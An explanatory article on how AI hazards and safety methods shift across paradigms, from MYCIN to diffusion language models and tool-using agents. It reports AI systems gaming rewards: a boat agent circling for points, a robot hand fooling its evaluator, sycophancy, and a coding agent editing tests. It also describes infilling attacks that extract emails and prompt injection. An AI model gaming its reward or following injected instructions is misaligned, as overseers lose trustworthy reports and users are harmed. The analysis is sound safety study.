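# How AI risks change across paradigms, and whether safety methods carry over

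## What is an AI paradigm, and when does a safety method carry over to another?

An AI paradigm is a kind of AI system together with the techniques engineers use to build it. The field has gone through several. In the 1980s many prominent systems followed rules that people had written by hand, while most of today's leading systems are neural networks that learn their behaviour from very large amounts of text. Safety methods are the tests, monitoring tools and training procedures that developers use to try to prevent harm, and developers usually work them out on whichever paradigm is dominant at the time. When the paradigm changes, some of these methods keep working, some stop working, and others still produce results that no longer mean what they used to.

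### From hand-written rules to learned behaviour

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules, such as "if these symptoms and that test result, then this diagnosis", and chains them together to reach an answer. With enough time, a person can read the rules and retrace the chain. A statistical classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and not spam, and learns the boundaries between them from labelled examples. An engineer chooses the form of the model and supplies the data, and a fitting procedure sets the model's parameters. A reinforcement-learning agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot, acts in an environment over many steps. It receives a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more frequent.

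Engineers can build both classifiers and agents out of neural networks. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. To set the weights, a training program starts with random values, runs an example through the network and measures the error in the output. It then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, adjusts all the weights slightly in the directions that reduce it, and repeats the process many times. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it turns an input into an output, and they differ with every input.

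A language model is a neural network for text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a relatively small model with a vocabulary of 155,136 tokens, 4,096 numbers in each vector, 32 layers and 7.62 billion weights. The table that turns tokens into vectors contains about 0.64 billion of those weights, and nearly all the rest are in the layers.

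That model, like most language models, is a transformer. A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the text. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, so the vector at each position is a running total of the layers' updates so far. This running total is called the residual stream. Layers update it using attention, which moves information between positions, for instance from a name to a later pronoun, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. The model converts the final total into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Probing methods, which try to read information out of activations, and steering methods, which alter activations to change behaviour, often work on the residual stream.

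### Language models of different designs

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it. In training, the model predicts the next token of existing text, and a restriction on attention called the causal mask prevents it from using later tokens. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Developers usually train the model further, for example to give answers that people rate highly.

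Attention compares every position in a text with every other, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the computation attention needs. State-space models instead compress the preceding text into a state of fixed size and update it with each new token, so their computation grows only in proportion to the length. The best known is Mamba, which Gu and Dao presented in *Mamba* (2023). Compression can lose detail that a transformer keeps available, and hybrids combine the two designs. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) compared models of 8 billion parameters trained on the same data. A hybrid in which only 7% of the layers were attention layers beat the pure transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. *CoFrGeNet* (2026), which proposes replacements for parts of the transformer, still calls transformers the state of the art in language generation.

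Diffusion language models drop the left-to-right order. In the common masked version, training hides a random share of the tokens in a text, from almost none to almost all, and the model learns to restore them from the remaining tokens on both sides. To generate text, the model starts from a block of masks and predicts every hidden token at once. It keeps the most probable predictions, leaves the rest masked, and repeats until the block is full. The network can still be a transformer. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) explains that LLaDA, an early large model of this type, resembles a standard transformer except that it lacks a causal mask.

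Companies now release and sell diffusion language models. Before instruction training, Nie and colleagues' diffusion model averaged 63.9 on a set of benchmarks, against 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model of similar size. After instruction training, it scored 67.1 against Qwen2.5's 77.1. The paper attributes this gap largely to reinforcement learning, which only Qwen2.5 had received. Google's DiffusionGemma refines 256 tokens in parallel. In Google's own benchmarks, it runs about three and a half times as fast as a Gemma 4 model of the same size but scores lower on every quality test, according to The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*. The start-up Inception sells a diffusion model for search, voice and coding products, and claims in *Introducing Mercury 2.5* (2026) that its quality is comparable to that of the large laboratories' cheaper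 models.

Another design is the planner with a learned world model, which predicts how an environment will change, often in response to particular actions. The planner uses the world model to simulate candidate actions, scores the predicted outcomes and carries out the action that scores best. *World Models* (2026) surveys recurrent, transformer-based and diffusion-based versions, and the networks in a planner can be any of these, so the type of network does not determine whether a system belongs in this category. According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), a network becomes like a world model only when its hidden state represents how the outside state evolves across possible futures, so a Mamba model that only remembers a long text does not qualify.

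### Artefacts and techniques

A transformer can be a chatbot, a diffusion model or part of a planner, so a list of paradigms easily mixes kinds of system with ways of building them. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes artefacts from techniques. An artefact is a conception of what an AI system is and does, such as an autonomous agent or a personal assistant. A technique is a method for developing one, such as deep learning or evolutionary search. An artefact and a technique together loosely define a paradigm.

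Their example is a classifier, such as one that sorts hospital patients by risk. Engineers can build it as a simple decision tree, in which each branch tests one of the original attributes, such as age or blood pressure, and a doctor can follow the path to the answer. Or they can train a deep network on the same records, which spreads the decision over a very large number of weights. The artefact is a classifier in both cases, but interpretability, or working out how the system arrives at its output, is a serious difficulty for the network and a much smaller one for the tree. A safety problem may therefore depend on the combination of artefact and technique.

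The artefact can also change while the technique stays the same. Self-driving projects of the 1980s and 1990s concentrated on driver assistance and communication between vehicles, whereas later ones aimed at cars that drive themselves. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that the later aim raises much broader safety concerns, whatever the software. With language models, either the technique or the artefact can change alone. If a company replaces an autoregressive chatbot with a diffusion chatbot, only the technique changes, and a tool that depends on left-to-right generation may stop working. If the company instead lets the old chatbot run commands on a computer, the artefact becomes an agent with the same underlying technique, and a filter that checks single replies for offensive content may be inadequate.

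Changes of technique also come in degrees. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes how Google made DiffusionGemma by fine-tuning the autoregressive Gemma 4, using less than 10% of the original training budget in tokens. DiffusionGemma can still generate text one token at a time, with a minor loss of quality. Such a system is hard to place wholly in one paradigm or the other.

### The five-year lag

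Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used their distinction between techniques and artefacts to find out which paradigms safety researchers had studied, and when. They defined 14 categories of technique, from planning to neural networks, and 10 of artefact. The artefact categories include "extractors", which retrieve things from a store of knowledge, as expert systems do, and "estimators", such as classifiers. They also grouped safety problems into 22 issues, including adversarial attacks, privacy and interruptibility. They then searched AI Topics, an archive kept by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and found about 111,000 documents from 1970 to 2017. About 11,000 were research papers, and most of the others were press articles. Filtering for more than 100 safety-related terms left about 21,000 documents, of which only about 1,500 were research papers.

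They then compared each category's share of all the research papers with its share of the safety papers. Knowledge representation, the technique behind expert systems, peaked in the mid-1980s in AI research overall and in the early 1990s in the safety papers. For extractors, the two peaks came in the late 1980s and the early 1990s, and for agents, in the late 1990s and the early 2000s. Planning had a similar delay of a few years. The paper estimates the lag at roughly five years and concludes that safety researchers react to paradigms that are already dominant and neglect the others.

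The counts by issue show the same pattern, with some oddities. Among the techniques, papers on adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to make a system fail, mentioned only neural networks. Papers on specifying a system's goals, and on supervising it at scale, mentioned only reinforcement learning. Yet the counts showed no link between reinforcement learning and safe exploration or side effects, although one would most expect those problems in an agent that learns by trying things out. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that AI Topics may not cover the venues that publish such work. That seems likely, because Leike and colleagues had released a set of small test environments for the safety of reinforcement-learning agents in 2017.

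The method has other limits. A keyword count can show that a paper mentions two things, but not that it studies how they relate. The safety terms are broad enough to include plagiarism and hacking. Fifteen hundred papers over 48 years is about 30 a year, and presumably far fewer in the early decades, so a peak around 1990 may reflect only a small number of papers. The cases behind the five-year figure also overlap, since knowledge representation and extractors largely reflect the same wave of expert systems. The direction of the lag is plausible, but its length is a rough estimate.

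The data also stop before large language models became widespread. Safety work on diffusion language models has come faster than the old pattern would suggest: LLaDA appeared in 2025, and by the spring of 2026 at least two groups had tested models of its type for leaks of training data. (A first paper is not a peak, so the two intervals are not strictly comparable.)

### Three senses of transfer

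A lag does little harm if methods from the old paradigm still work in the new one. A 2018 post on the blog foldl.me used the term "paradigmatic gap" for the worry that they will not, and gave street traffic as an example. Cities already had collisions when people travelled by horse, but the remedies of that time look nothing like airbags and stop lights.

A safety method can transfer to a new system in three senses. In the weakest sense, developers can run it on the new system at all. In a more demanding sense, it works about as well there, so that a test catches a similar share of the faults. In the sense that matters most for a decision about safety, the result still supports the same conclusion. A method can transfer in one sense but not another. For example, a test may catch the familiar faults as reliably as before but justify less confidence, because the new system can fail in ways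 that the old one could not.

The leak tests show all three. Language models memorise parts of their training text, sometimes including private details. The usual test gives the model the beginning of a training passage (the prefix) and checks whether it reproduces the rest. This suits an autoregressive model, which generates text from beginning to end.

In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an autoregressive model and a diffusion model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data with the same set-up. They then trained both briefly on the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence. They took 3,000 passages that led up to an email address and counted an address as extractable if the model had at least a 50% chance of producing it at least once in 10,000 attempts. When a single attempt succeeds with probability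 q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^n, so the threshold for q is about 0.007%. The autoregressive model had 213 extractable addresses. The diffusion model had 16 when it filled in one token per step, and none when it filled in all the tokens in a single step.

The test also runs on the new model, but the developer now has to choose the number of steps. In a single step, the model has to predict every part of the address without seeing the other parts, whereas over many steps each correct token helps it predict the next. For the larger LLaDA-8B, the count rose from 9 with one step to 179 with many. A developer who ran the test in one step would get a reassuringly low count, largely because of the number of steps.

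Luo and colleagues concluded that diffusion models leak much less under prefix prompts. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, dropped the restriction to prefixes, since a diffusion model can fill a gap from both sides. They trained LLaDA-8B on 10,000 Enron messages and revealed 50 tokens of each 100-token passage. The model restored 1.95% of the hidden email addresses when they revealed the first 50 tokens, and 6.33% when they revealed 25 at each end. Researchers can still run the prefix test on a diffusion model, but here it found less than a third of what revealing the same amount of text at both ends found.

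Wang and Asokan also compared two diffusion models with LLaMA2-7B, an autoregressive model of similar size, after training all three on the emails. The table gives the share of email addresses that each attack recovered.

| Attack | LLaMA2-7B (autoregressive) | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text before the address, most probable continuation | 35.9% | 16.3% | 2.9% |
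| Text before the address, 16 attempts ranked with the help of the text after it | 49.9% | 23.4% | 4.7% |
| Gap filled directly from the text on both sides | not applicable | 40.5% | 10.8% |

In the first row, LLaDA leaks less than half as much as LLaMA2, and a company might choose it for that reason. But an attacker who has a redacted copy of the emails, perhaps one that a court ordered the company to release, can ask the model to fill in the blacked-out addresses, and LLaDA then restores 40.5% of them. Before it was trained on the Enron emails it could restore only 1.4%, so lucky guesses do not explain the figure. Under the strongest attack on each model, LLaMA2 still leaks more than LLaDA, but only about a quarter more, rather than more than twice as much. Dream remains well below both. The conclusion that diffusion models are much safer in this respect therefore holds for Dream but mostly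 fails for LLaDA, and the prefix test alone could not have revealed that difference.

How much LLaDA and Dream leak from their original training data remains unknown. That data is not public, so Wang and Asokan had to induce the memorisation themselves by training the models on a small collection for five passes. The prefix test can also miss memorised passages for reasons unrelated to diffusion. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) found that adding context to the prompt lowered the total number of extractable passages but made some passages extractable that the prefix alone had not revealed.

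Both groups responded by changing the definition of a leak. In their versions, a tester may hide the text at any set of positions in a training passage, and the passage counts as extracted if the model restores the hidden text exactly. The old prefix test is the special case in which the hidden positions all come at the end.

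## Which risks appear, disappear or change form when the way of building AI changes?

The tests for leaked training data followed one risk through one change of technique, but three broader hazards have persisted from the expert systems of the 1970s to today's language-model agents. Developers may state a system's objective wrongly, the system may meet conditions its design did not allow for, and someone may feed it hostile input. How much harm each hazard can do, and how to prevent that harm, depends on particular features of the system's design.

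*Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2019) lists features of AI systems that bear on their safety. Much safety research had studied reinforcement-learning agents or classifiers and assumed that other systems would have similar problems. The survey was meant to let researchers check that assumption. The features include whether engineers write a system's goals or the system infers them from data, who can change those goals, whether the system's actions can affect the mechanism that computes its reward, and how long it runs without a reset. The list draws on earlier literature and contains no measurements, so evidence of how much each feature matters has to come from actual systems.

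### Wrongly stated objectives

In an expert system, the designers' aims are implicit in many separate rules, and a wrong aim usually appears as an incomplete rule. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. One of its rules forbids tetracycline for children under eight. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) explains that the drug builds up in developing bone and blackens the permanent teeth, but neither fact appears in the program. If the infection threatens the child's life, a doctor who knows the reason for the rule can decide that black teeth are the lesser harm. MYCIN cannot make that exception, because it stores only the prohibition. But the fault is confined to that rule. MYCIN does not search for loopholes, and a programmer can add the exception, although Clancey found that people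 who had not written the rules had trouble modifying them.

Reinforcement learning states the objective in a single reward function and adds a search for whatever raises the reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players. The learning algorithm worked correctly, but the researchers had chosen the wrong score to reward.

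*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 cases in which an agent satisfied its objective as written without producing the result its designers wanted. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one misses, so a reward function that was adequate for one generation of agents can fail for the next. The problems caused by MYCIN's incomplete rules did not tend to get worse in this way as the program's reasoning improved.

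OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Feedback replaces a formula for the objective with a model of what people approve of, and mistakes then come from what the evaluators fail to see or happen to like. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object but instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluator.

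Developers of chat models use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give replies that people, or a model of their preferences, rate higher. Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan with a serious flaw. If raters tend to prefer praise, training makes the model praise plans more often, whatever their merits. Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree sycophancy. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) cites the sycophancy of OpenAI's chat models as a sign that reward hacking (gaming the reward) persists despite many proposed remedies. Sycophancy is harder to notice than a burning boat, since praise for a good plan looks the same whether or not it is honest.

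An agent that can run commands, edit files or operate other software may be able to use those tools to change how its reward is determined. If a company rewards a coding agent whenever a program passes a set of tests, and the agent can edit the test files, it can also earn the reward by changing the tests. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues list this feature as access to the reward system through the environment. Krakovna and colleagues call the problem reward tampering, and note that every objective physically exists somewhere, on a computer or in someone's head. A traffic-routing system whose reward depends on user satisfaction could raise its score by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach. MYCIN had no reward to tamper with, and the CoastRunners agent could act only inside the game.

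Çağatan and Zhao tested whether the older failures recur when a language model acts as the agent. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, Leike and colleagues' 2017 test environments, into text. Several of these environments have both a reward that the agent can observe and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. The prompts gave each model the grid and the available actions, but not the goal. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a circuit, and it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping on and off one arrow tile, even after noting the oscillation in its written reasoning. Its hidden score averaged 12.7, compared with 48.4 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps.

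GPT-5-mini's behaviour only partly resembles the CoastRunners case. It also earned less observed reward than completing laps (9.4 against 24.1), so it was a poor strategy by either measure, whereas the CoastRunners boat outscored human players. Withholding the goal also mattered. When the researchers told a third model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, slightly more than halfway to the Thinking model's score. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the unclear task is not the main cause of the failure, but on these figures it accounts for a large part of the failure.

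Their training experiments are stronger evidence. They trained smaller Qwen models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) directly on the observed reward. That reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding routine early, and then stopped exploring before they found the safe one. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not fix this.

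A good score on these tests can also mislead. In an environment that tests whether an agent resists interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached roughly the maximum hidden score. The transcripts showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it. The test still ran on the new kind of agent, but a high score was no longer a reason to think the agent would accept being switched off.

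### Failure in new conditions

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called expert systems brittle in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually failed to recognise their own limits. Within its scope, the medical expert system MYCIN did better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists in bacterial diseases. But if a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course ended. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms and antibiotics, and had no way to represent a patient's death.

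Rules can also fail within their own subject. Clancey describes an outbreak of coccidioides meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area among patients who had not travelled to the San Joaquin Valley, where people normally caught the infection. Freak winds had carried the organism to them. A specialist who understands how the infection spreads could work this out, but MYCIN's rules could not lead to the diagnosis.

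A program may need to revise its conclusions when it receives new information. In *COMMON SENSE REASONING*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy gives the example of asking a friend with a car for a ride. You drop the idea when you hear that the car is at the garage, then return to it when you learn that the car will be ready in half an hour. Standard logical deduction can't do this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a program holds a conclusion only until contrary facts arrive. MYCIN had a small version of this, in which certain rules ran after all the others and could change a tentative conclusion.

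Writing more exact rules did not fully solve the problem. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, pointed out that when programmers replace a general rule with the precise conditions for its use, the program needs more information at every step and may fail to apply the rule where it would have helped.

Systems that learn from data rely on patterns in that data rather than on an explicit list of conclusions that can be revised. They fail when conditions change so that the patterns no longer hold, a change researchers call distributional shift. For example, a classifier trained on scans from one hospital's machine may do worse on scans from another. An agent can also fail by staying competent in the new conditions while pursuing a goal its designers did not intend (goal misgeneralisation).

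One of the gridworlds tests for distributional shift by changing the position of lava that the agent must avoid. The maximum score is about 40, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged −6.5 and GPT-5-mini averaged −34.1. In one run GPT-5-mini found its way around the lava, and in another it misjudged its position and moved up while still beneath a lava tile. But nobody had trained these models on the original layout, so their low scores probably reflect poor spatial reasoning more than distributional shift in the usual sense.

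Another of the old problems, that an agent may have to do something dangerous to learn that it is dangerous, almost disappeared. A reinforcement-learning agent typically starts with random behaviour, so it may have to enter water to learn to avoid it. All four language models scored close to the maximum of about 45 on Island Navigation, the gridworld for this problem, presumably because they had learned from text that an agent should keep out of water.

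Chat models have a different weakness. They accept any text and can always continue it, so they can make up facts. If someone asks about an obscure scientist, a chat model may supply a birthplace and a prize that are typical of biographies but entirely false. MYCIN had a closed vocabulary, so it could recommend the wrong drug but not one that did not exist. When a doctor entered a bacterium outside that vocabulary, such as the one behind the newly understood Legionnaires' disease, it returned "unrecognized response".

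Scoring can encourage models to invent facts. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)c, which is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess with some chance of being correct raises the expected score, but with a three-point penalty, the guess must be more than 75% likely to be correct. Invented facts are therefore partly the result of a wrongly stated objective. A better scoring rule would reduce them if the model can estimate how likely it is to be correct.

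The same error can also become more dangerous when the type of AI system changes. MYCIN lacked common sense, but a doctor was there to supply it. A member of McCarthy's audience proposed that the patient is safe only if at least two of the three participants (program, doctor and patient) have common sense. When a person asks a chatbot for medical advice, no doctor is involved, so an error that a doctor would have caught may reach the patient.

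Tool-using agents add persistence, meaning that they run for a long time without a reset. The 2019 survey lists this feature because it gives a system more opportunity to drift from its specification and to meet unfamiliar conditions. For example, an agent that invents the name of a file early in a task may base many later actions on that error.

### Hostile input

MYCIN's users answered its questions with single words or set phrases, but they could still enter false data. If a user falsely stated that a patient with bacterial meningitis was taking steroids, for instance, one rule would raise the suspicion of *E. coli* and two other organisms. The answer could not alter the rule, because the program kept its rules separate from the facts about a patient. A malicious user could therefore obtain only a recommendation that MYCIN's rules already allowed, but for the wrong patient. A doctor who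 asked why MYCIN made a recommendation could see the rules responsible. Finding the cause of an output is much harder in a deep network because the network is opaque.

An image classifier also keeps its input separate from its program, but an attacker can exploit what it has learned. The attacker calculates how each number in the image affects the output, then changes every number slightly in the direction that helps the attack. These small changes add up, which is easiest to see in a classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and sums the results. If an image has 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1 and every weight is of size 0.01, changing each number by 0.01, which a person would hardly notice, shifts the total by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15 when every change pushes it the same way. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only about 0.04. A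 classifier can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail when someone chooses the changes deliberately. Deep networks are more complicated, but the same method works on them.

When a classifier controls a machine, its mistakes can cause collisions rather than just wrong labels. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the safety of embodied AI, meaning systems such as robots and self-driving cars that act on the physical world. It describes how an attacker can fire a laser pulse at a vehicle's sensor, making the software detect an obstacle that isn't there and the vehicle brake hard. An unlucky reflection can cause the same error without an attacker.

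Language models remove the separation between data and instructions. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any document the model reads all enter as tokens in one sequence, and the model has to infer from wording, position and special markers which passages to follow. An instruction hidden in a web page or an email can therefore influence its behaviour, an attack called prompt injection. One question in the 2019 survey is which orders a digital assistant can take, and from whom. The programmer settles this in code in a rule-based program, but in a language model it depends largely on a learned tendency.

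If an attacker puts instructions in a document, the likely damage from a chat model that only summarises documents is a misleading summary. An agent that can also send messages or change files may carry out the instructions. Developers can train a model to disregard instructions in documents, but the training may not cover every wording. They can also limit what an agent may do after it has read text from an untrusted source. This limit works even if the model does not recognise the attack, but it makes the agent less useful.

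### Do old hazards remain when new ones arrive?

In robotics, old risks remain when new ones appear, according to Feng and colleagues, who divide the field's safety concerns into three stages. Functional safety, which developed around industrial robots, deals with component failures and software faults. Physical safety came with robots that work beside people, and limits the force and pressure of contact. Behavioural safety deals with harmful decisions, which a robot can make even when all its parts are working. Feng and colleagues call the stages "cumulative rather than substitutive", since a robot that runs on a language model still needs mechanical interlocks and safe contact. They base this on engineering standards and research literature, not accident counts, but the reasoning is sound because a new controller leaves the old motors and joints in place. The new controller's own safeguards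 don't cover the old hazards either. For example, a filter that checks a language model's text for harmful content cannot detect whether a movement exceeds the hardware's safe limits.

Outside robotics, a new system that contains an older one also keeps the older one's risks. An agent built on a chat model keeps the chat model's tendencies to flatter and to invent facts, and can also act on them. A developer who puts a hand-written filter around a chatbot brings back the problem of incomplete rules.

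A hazard can disappear when a new system entirely replaces the old one. A hospital that replaced MYCIN with a language model would no longer have a program that rejects every bacterium missing from its list, but it would face invented facts and hidden instructions, which could not occur in MYCIN. Conversely, a bank that replaces its chatbot with a menu of fixed choices eliminates prompt injection but offers a narrower service. Risks therefore do not always accumulate, although they probably will in agents that combine a language model with databases, ordinary software and hand-written checks.

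| Hazard | Expert system | Reinforcement-learning agent | Chat model | Tool-using agent | Design feature behind the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly stated objective | Incomplete rule | High score without the intended result | Flattery that earns high ratings | Gaming or altering the scorer | Where the objective is stored, and whether the system can reach it |
| New conditions | Brittle rules, outdated conclusions | Distributional shift | Invented facts | Actions that rely on invented facts | Whether knowledge is in rules or learned patterns, and whether the range of outputs is closed or open |
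| Hostile input | False data | Altered images or sensor signals | Hidden instructions that distort a reply | Hidden instructions that trigger an action | Whether data and instructions share a channel, and what the system can do |

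## How does the opacity of deep learning differ from that of earlier decision systems?

A decision system is opaque when the people affected by it or responsible for it cannot see why it gave a particular output. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguished three sources of opacity in systems that sort and rank, such as spam filters and credit scoring systems. A company or state may keep the system secret. The people concerned may lack the technical training to read it. Or the system may have learned to combine so many quantities at once that its workings do not match the way even experts reason.

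These three sources of opacity affect different people. Secrecy prevents outsiders from inspecting the system, but the company's own engineers can still read it. Lack of training prevents most users, but not specialists, from understanding it. The mismatch between how the system works and how humans reason affects everyone, including the engineers who built it.

Expert systems were opaque mainly to people who lacked the training to read them. The rules were explicit, but a reader had to know both the programming notation and the subject. The scoring tools that courts and lenders use are often opaque because their workings are secret. Deep networks are opaque mainly because their computations don't match the way people reason. Secrecy often adds to the problem, because many companies do not publish their models' weights.

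### One decision, three systems

Suppose an official has to judge whether a 22-year-old man with two earlier arrests is likely to be arrested again after he leaves prison. The official could use an expert system, a scoring rule or a deep network.

MYCIN started from the conclusion it had to reach and worked backwards. It looked for rules that could establish the conclusion, then for rules or answers from the doctor that could establish the conditions of those rules. A similar program for the prison decision might have three rules:

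- If a person has two or more earlier arrests, the record is "repeated".
- If the record is repeated and the person is under 25, the risk is high.
- If the risk is high, recommend supervision.

The official can ask how the program reached its recommendation and trace it back through the rules. The program recommended supervision because the man's risk was high, which followed from his being under 25 and having a record of repeated arrests. MYCIN printed its rules in English in response to such questions. The printed rules are the ones the program applied, so the man knows what he can dispute. If one of the arrests belonged to somebody else with the same name, he does not have a record of repeated arrests and the recommendation no longer follows.

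The chain of rules does not show whether the rules are good. The program does not store the reasons for them, just as MYCIN did not store the reason for its tetracycline rule, so anyone who wants to know why the limit is 25 and not 30 has to ask whoever wrote the rule.

A scoring rule adds up points. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reproduces one that a learning algorithm called RiskSLIM derived from criminal records. It estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release. A person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. Being 40 or older takes a point away. The man has two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, so he scores 1 + 1 = 2, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1%. The percentages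 in the published table fit the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)),

so each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. At 30 he would have scored 1, for a risk of 50%, and at 40 he would have scored 0, for a risk of 26.9%. He can check the sum on paper and see that his job and his neighbourhood played no part in it.

An engineer could also train a deep network on the same records. With five inputs, two layers of 100 units each and one output, it would have 5 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 = 10,600 weights, plus a constant for each unit. Suppose the first unit multiplies the man's age in decades by −0.7 and his prior arrests by 0.9, then adds 0.1. The result is −0.7 × 2.2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.36. Each of the 100 units in the next layer receives this number and combines it with the numbers from the other 99 units in the first layer, using its own weights.

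Anyone who has the weights can repeat every step and get the same answer, but nobody gave the 0.36 a meaning, and it does not stand for "youth" or "repeated record". Training produced that mixture of age and arrests because it reduced the error when combined with the other mixtures. A unit of this type also outputs zero whenever its sum is negative, so one more arrest can matter a great deal for one person and not at all for another. There is therefore no fixed number of points per arrest to report to the man. This difficulty is far greater in a language model with billions of weights.

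In 2016 AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled observers. An engineer could in principle inspect every parameter in the program, but a year later the robot ethicist Alan Winfield told Scientific American that people still could not explain the move.

Before large language models existed, writers on machine ethics were already comparing how easily decision trees and neural networks could be inspected. In one of their thought experiments, a bank uses a learned algorithm to judge loan applications and does not tell it the applicants' race. The approval rate for black applicants falls anyway. Testers submit ten equally well-qualified applications, and the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a decision tree, an auditor may find a branch that uses the applicants' addresses, which can act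 as a substitute for race. If it is a complicated neural network, finding the reason may be nearly impossible. The test exposes the discrimination in both cases, but a readable model also lets the bank find the cause, which gives it a good idea of what to change.

### COMPAS, a simple model kept secret

Courts in the United States use a risk score called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in decisions about bail and parole. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the main version of COMPAS uses the answers to 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents have ever been in jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. It produces a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is labeled low and 8 to 10 is labeled high. Equivant, formerly Northpointe, owns COMPAS and has not published how it turns the answers into a score.

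Experts designed COMPAS by hand, without a standard learning algorithm. Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand it if the company released it. COMPAS is therefore opaque because of secrecy rather than complexity.

Secrecy can do harm even when the formula is simple. In Rudin's example, the people who enter the data mistype 1% of the items. With 130 items, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%, and a defendant who cannot see how the answers affect the score is unlikely to notice which errors matter. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know they need to.

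*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) tested whether the 137 questions improved the predictions, using public records of defendants' COMPAS scores and whether they committed another crime within two years. A standard statistical formula that used only age and number of previous convictions predicted about as well as COMPAS. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that COMPAS was 65.4% accurate and a formula with seven inputs was 66.6% accurate, so COMPAS's extra questions added almost nothing. All these methods were wrong about a third of the time.

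Dressel and Farid also recruited 400 people online with little or no expertise in criminal justice and showed each 50 short descriptions of defendants. The participants were right 62% of the time on average. Pooling their answers raised accuracy to 67%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Court Software No Better Than Mechanical Turk at Predicting Repeat Crime*. A later study, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, reproduced the result under similar conditions but found that algorithms can outperform people under other conditions. This finding qualifies the claim about human judgement but doesn't change the accuracy of the two-input formula.

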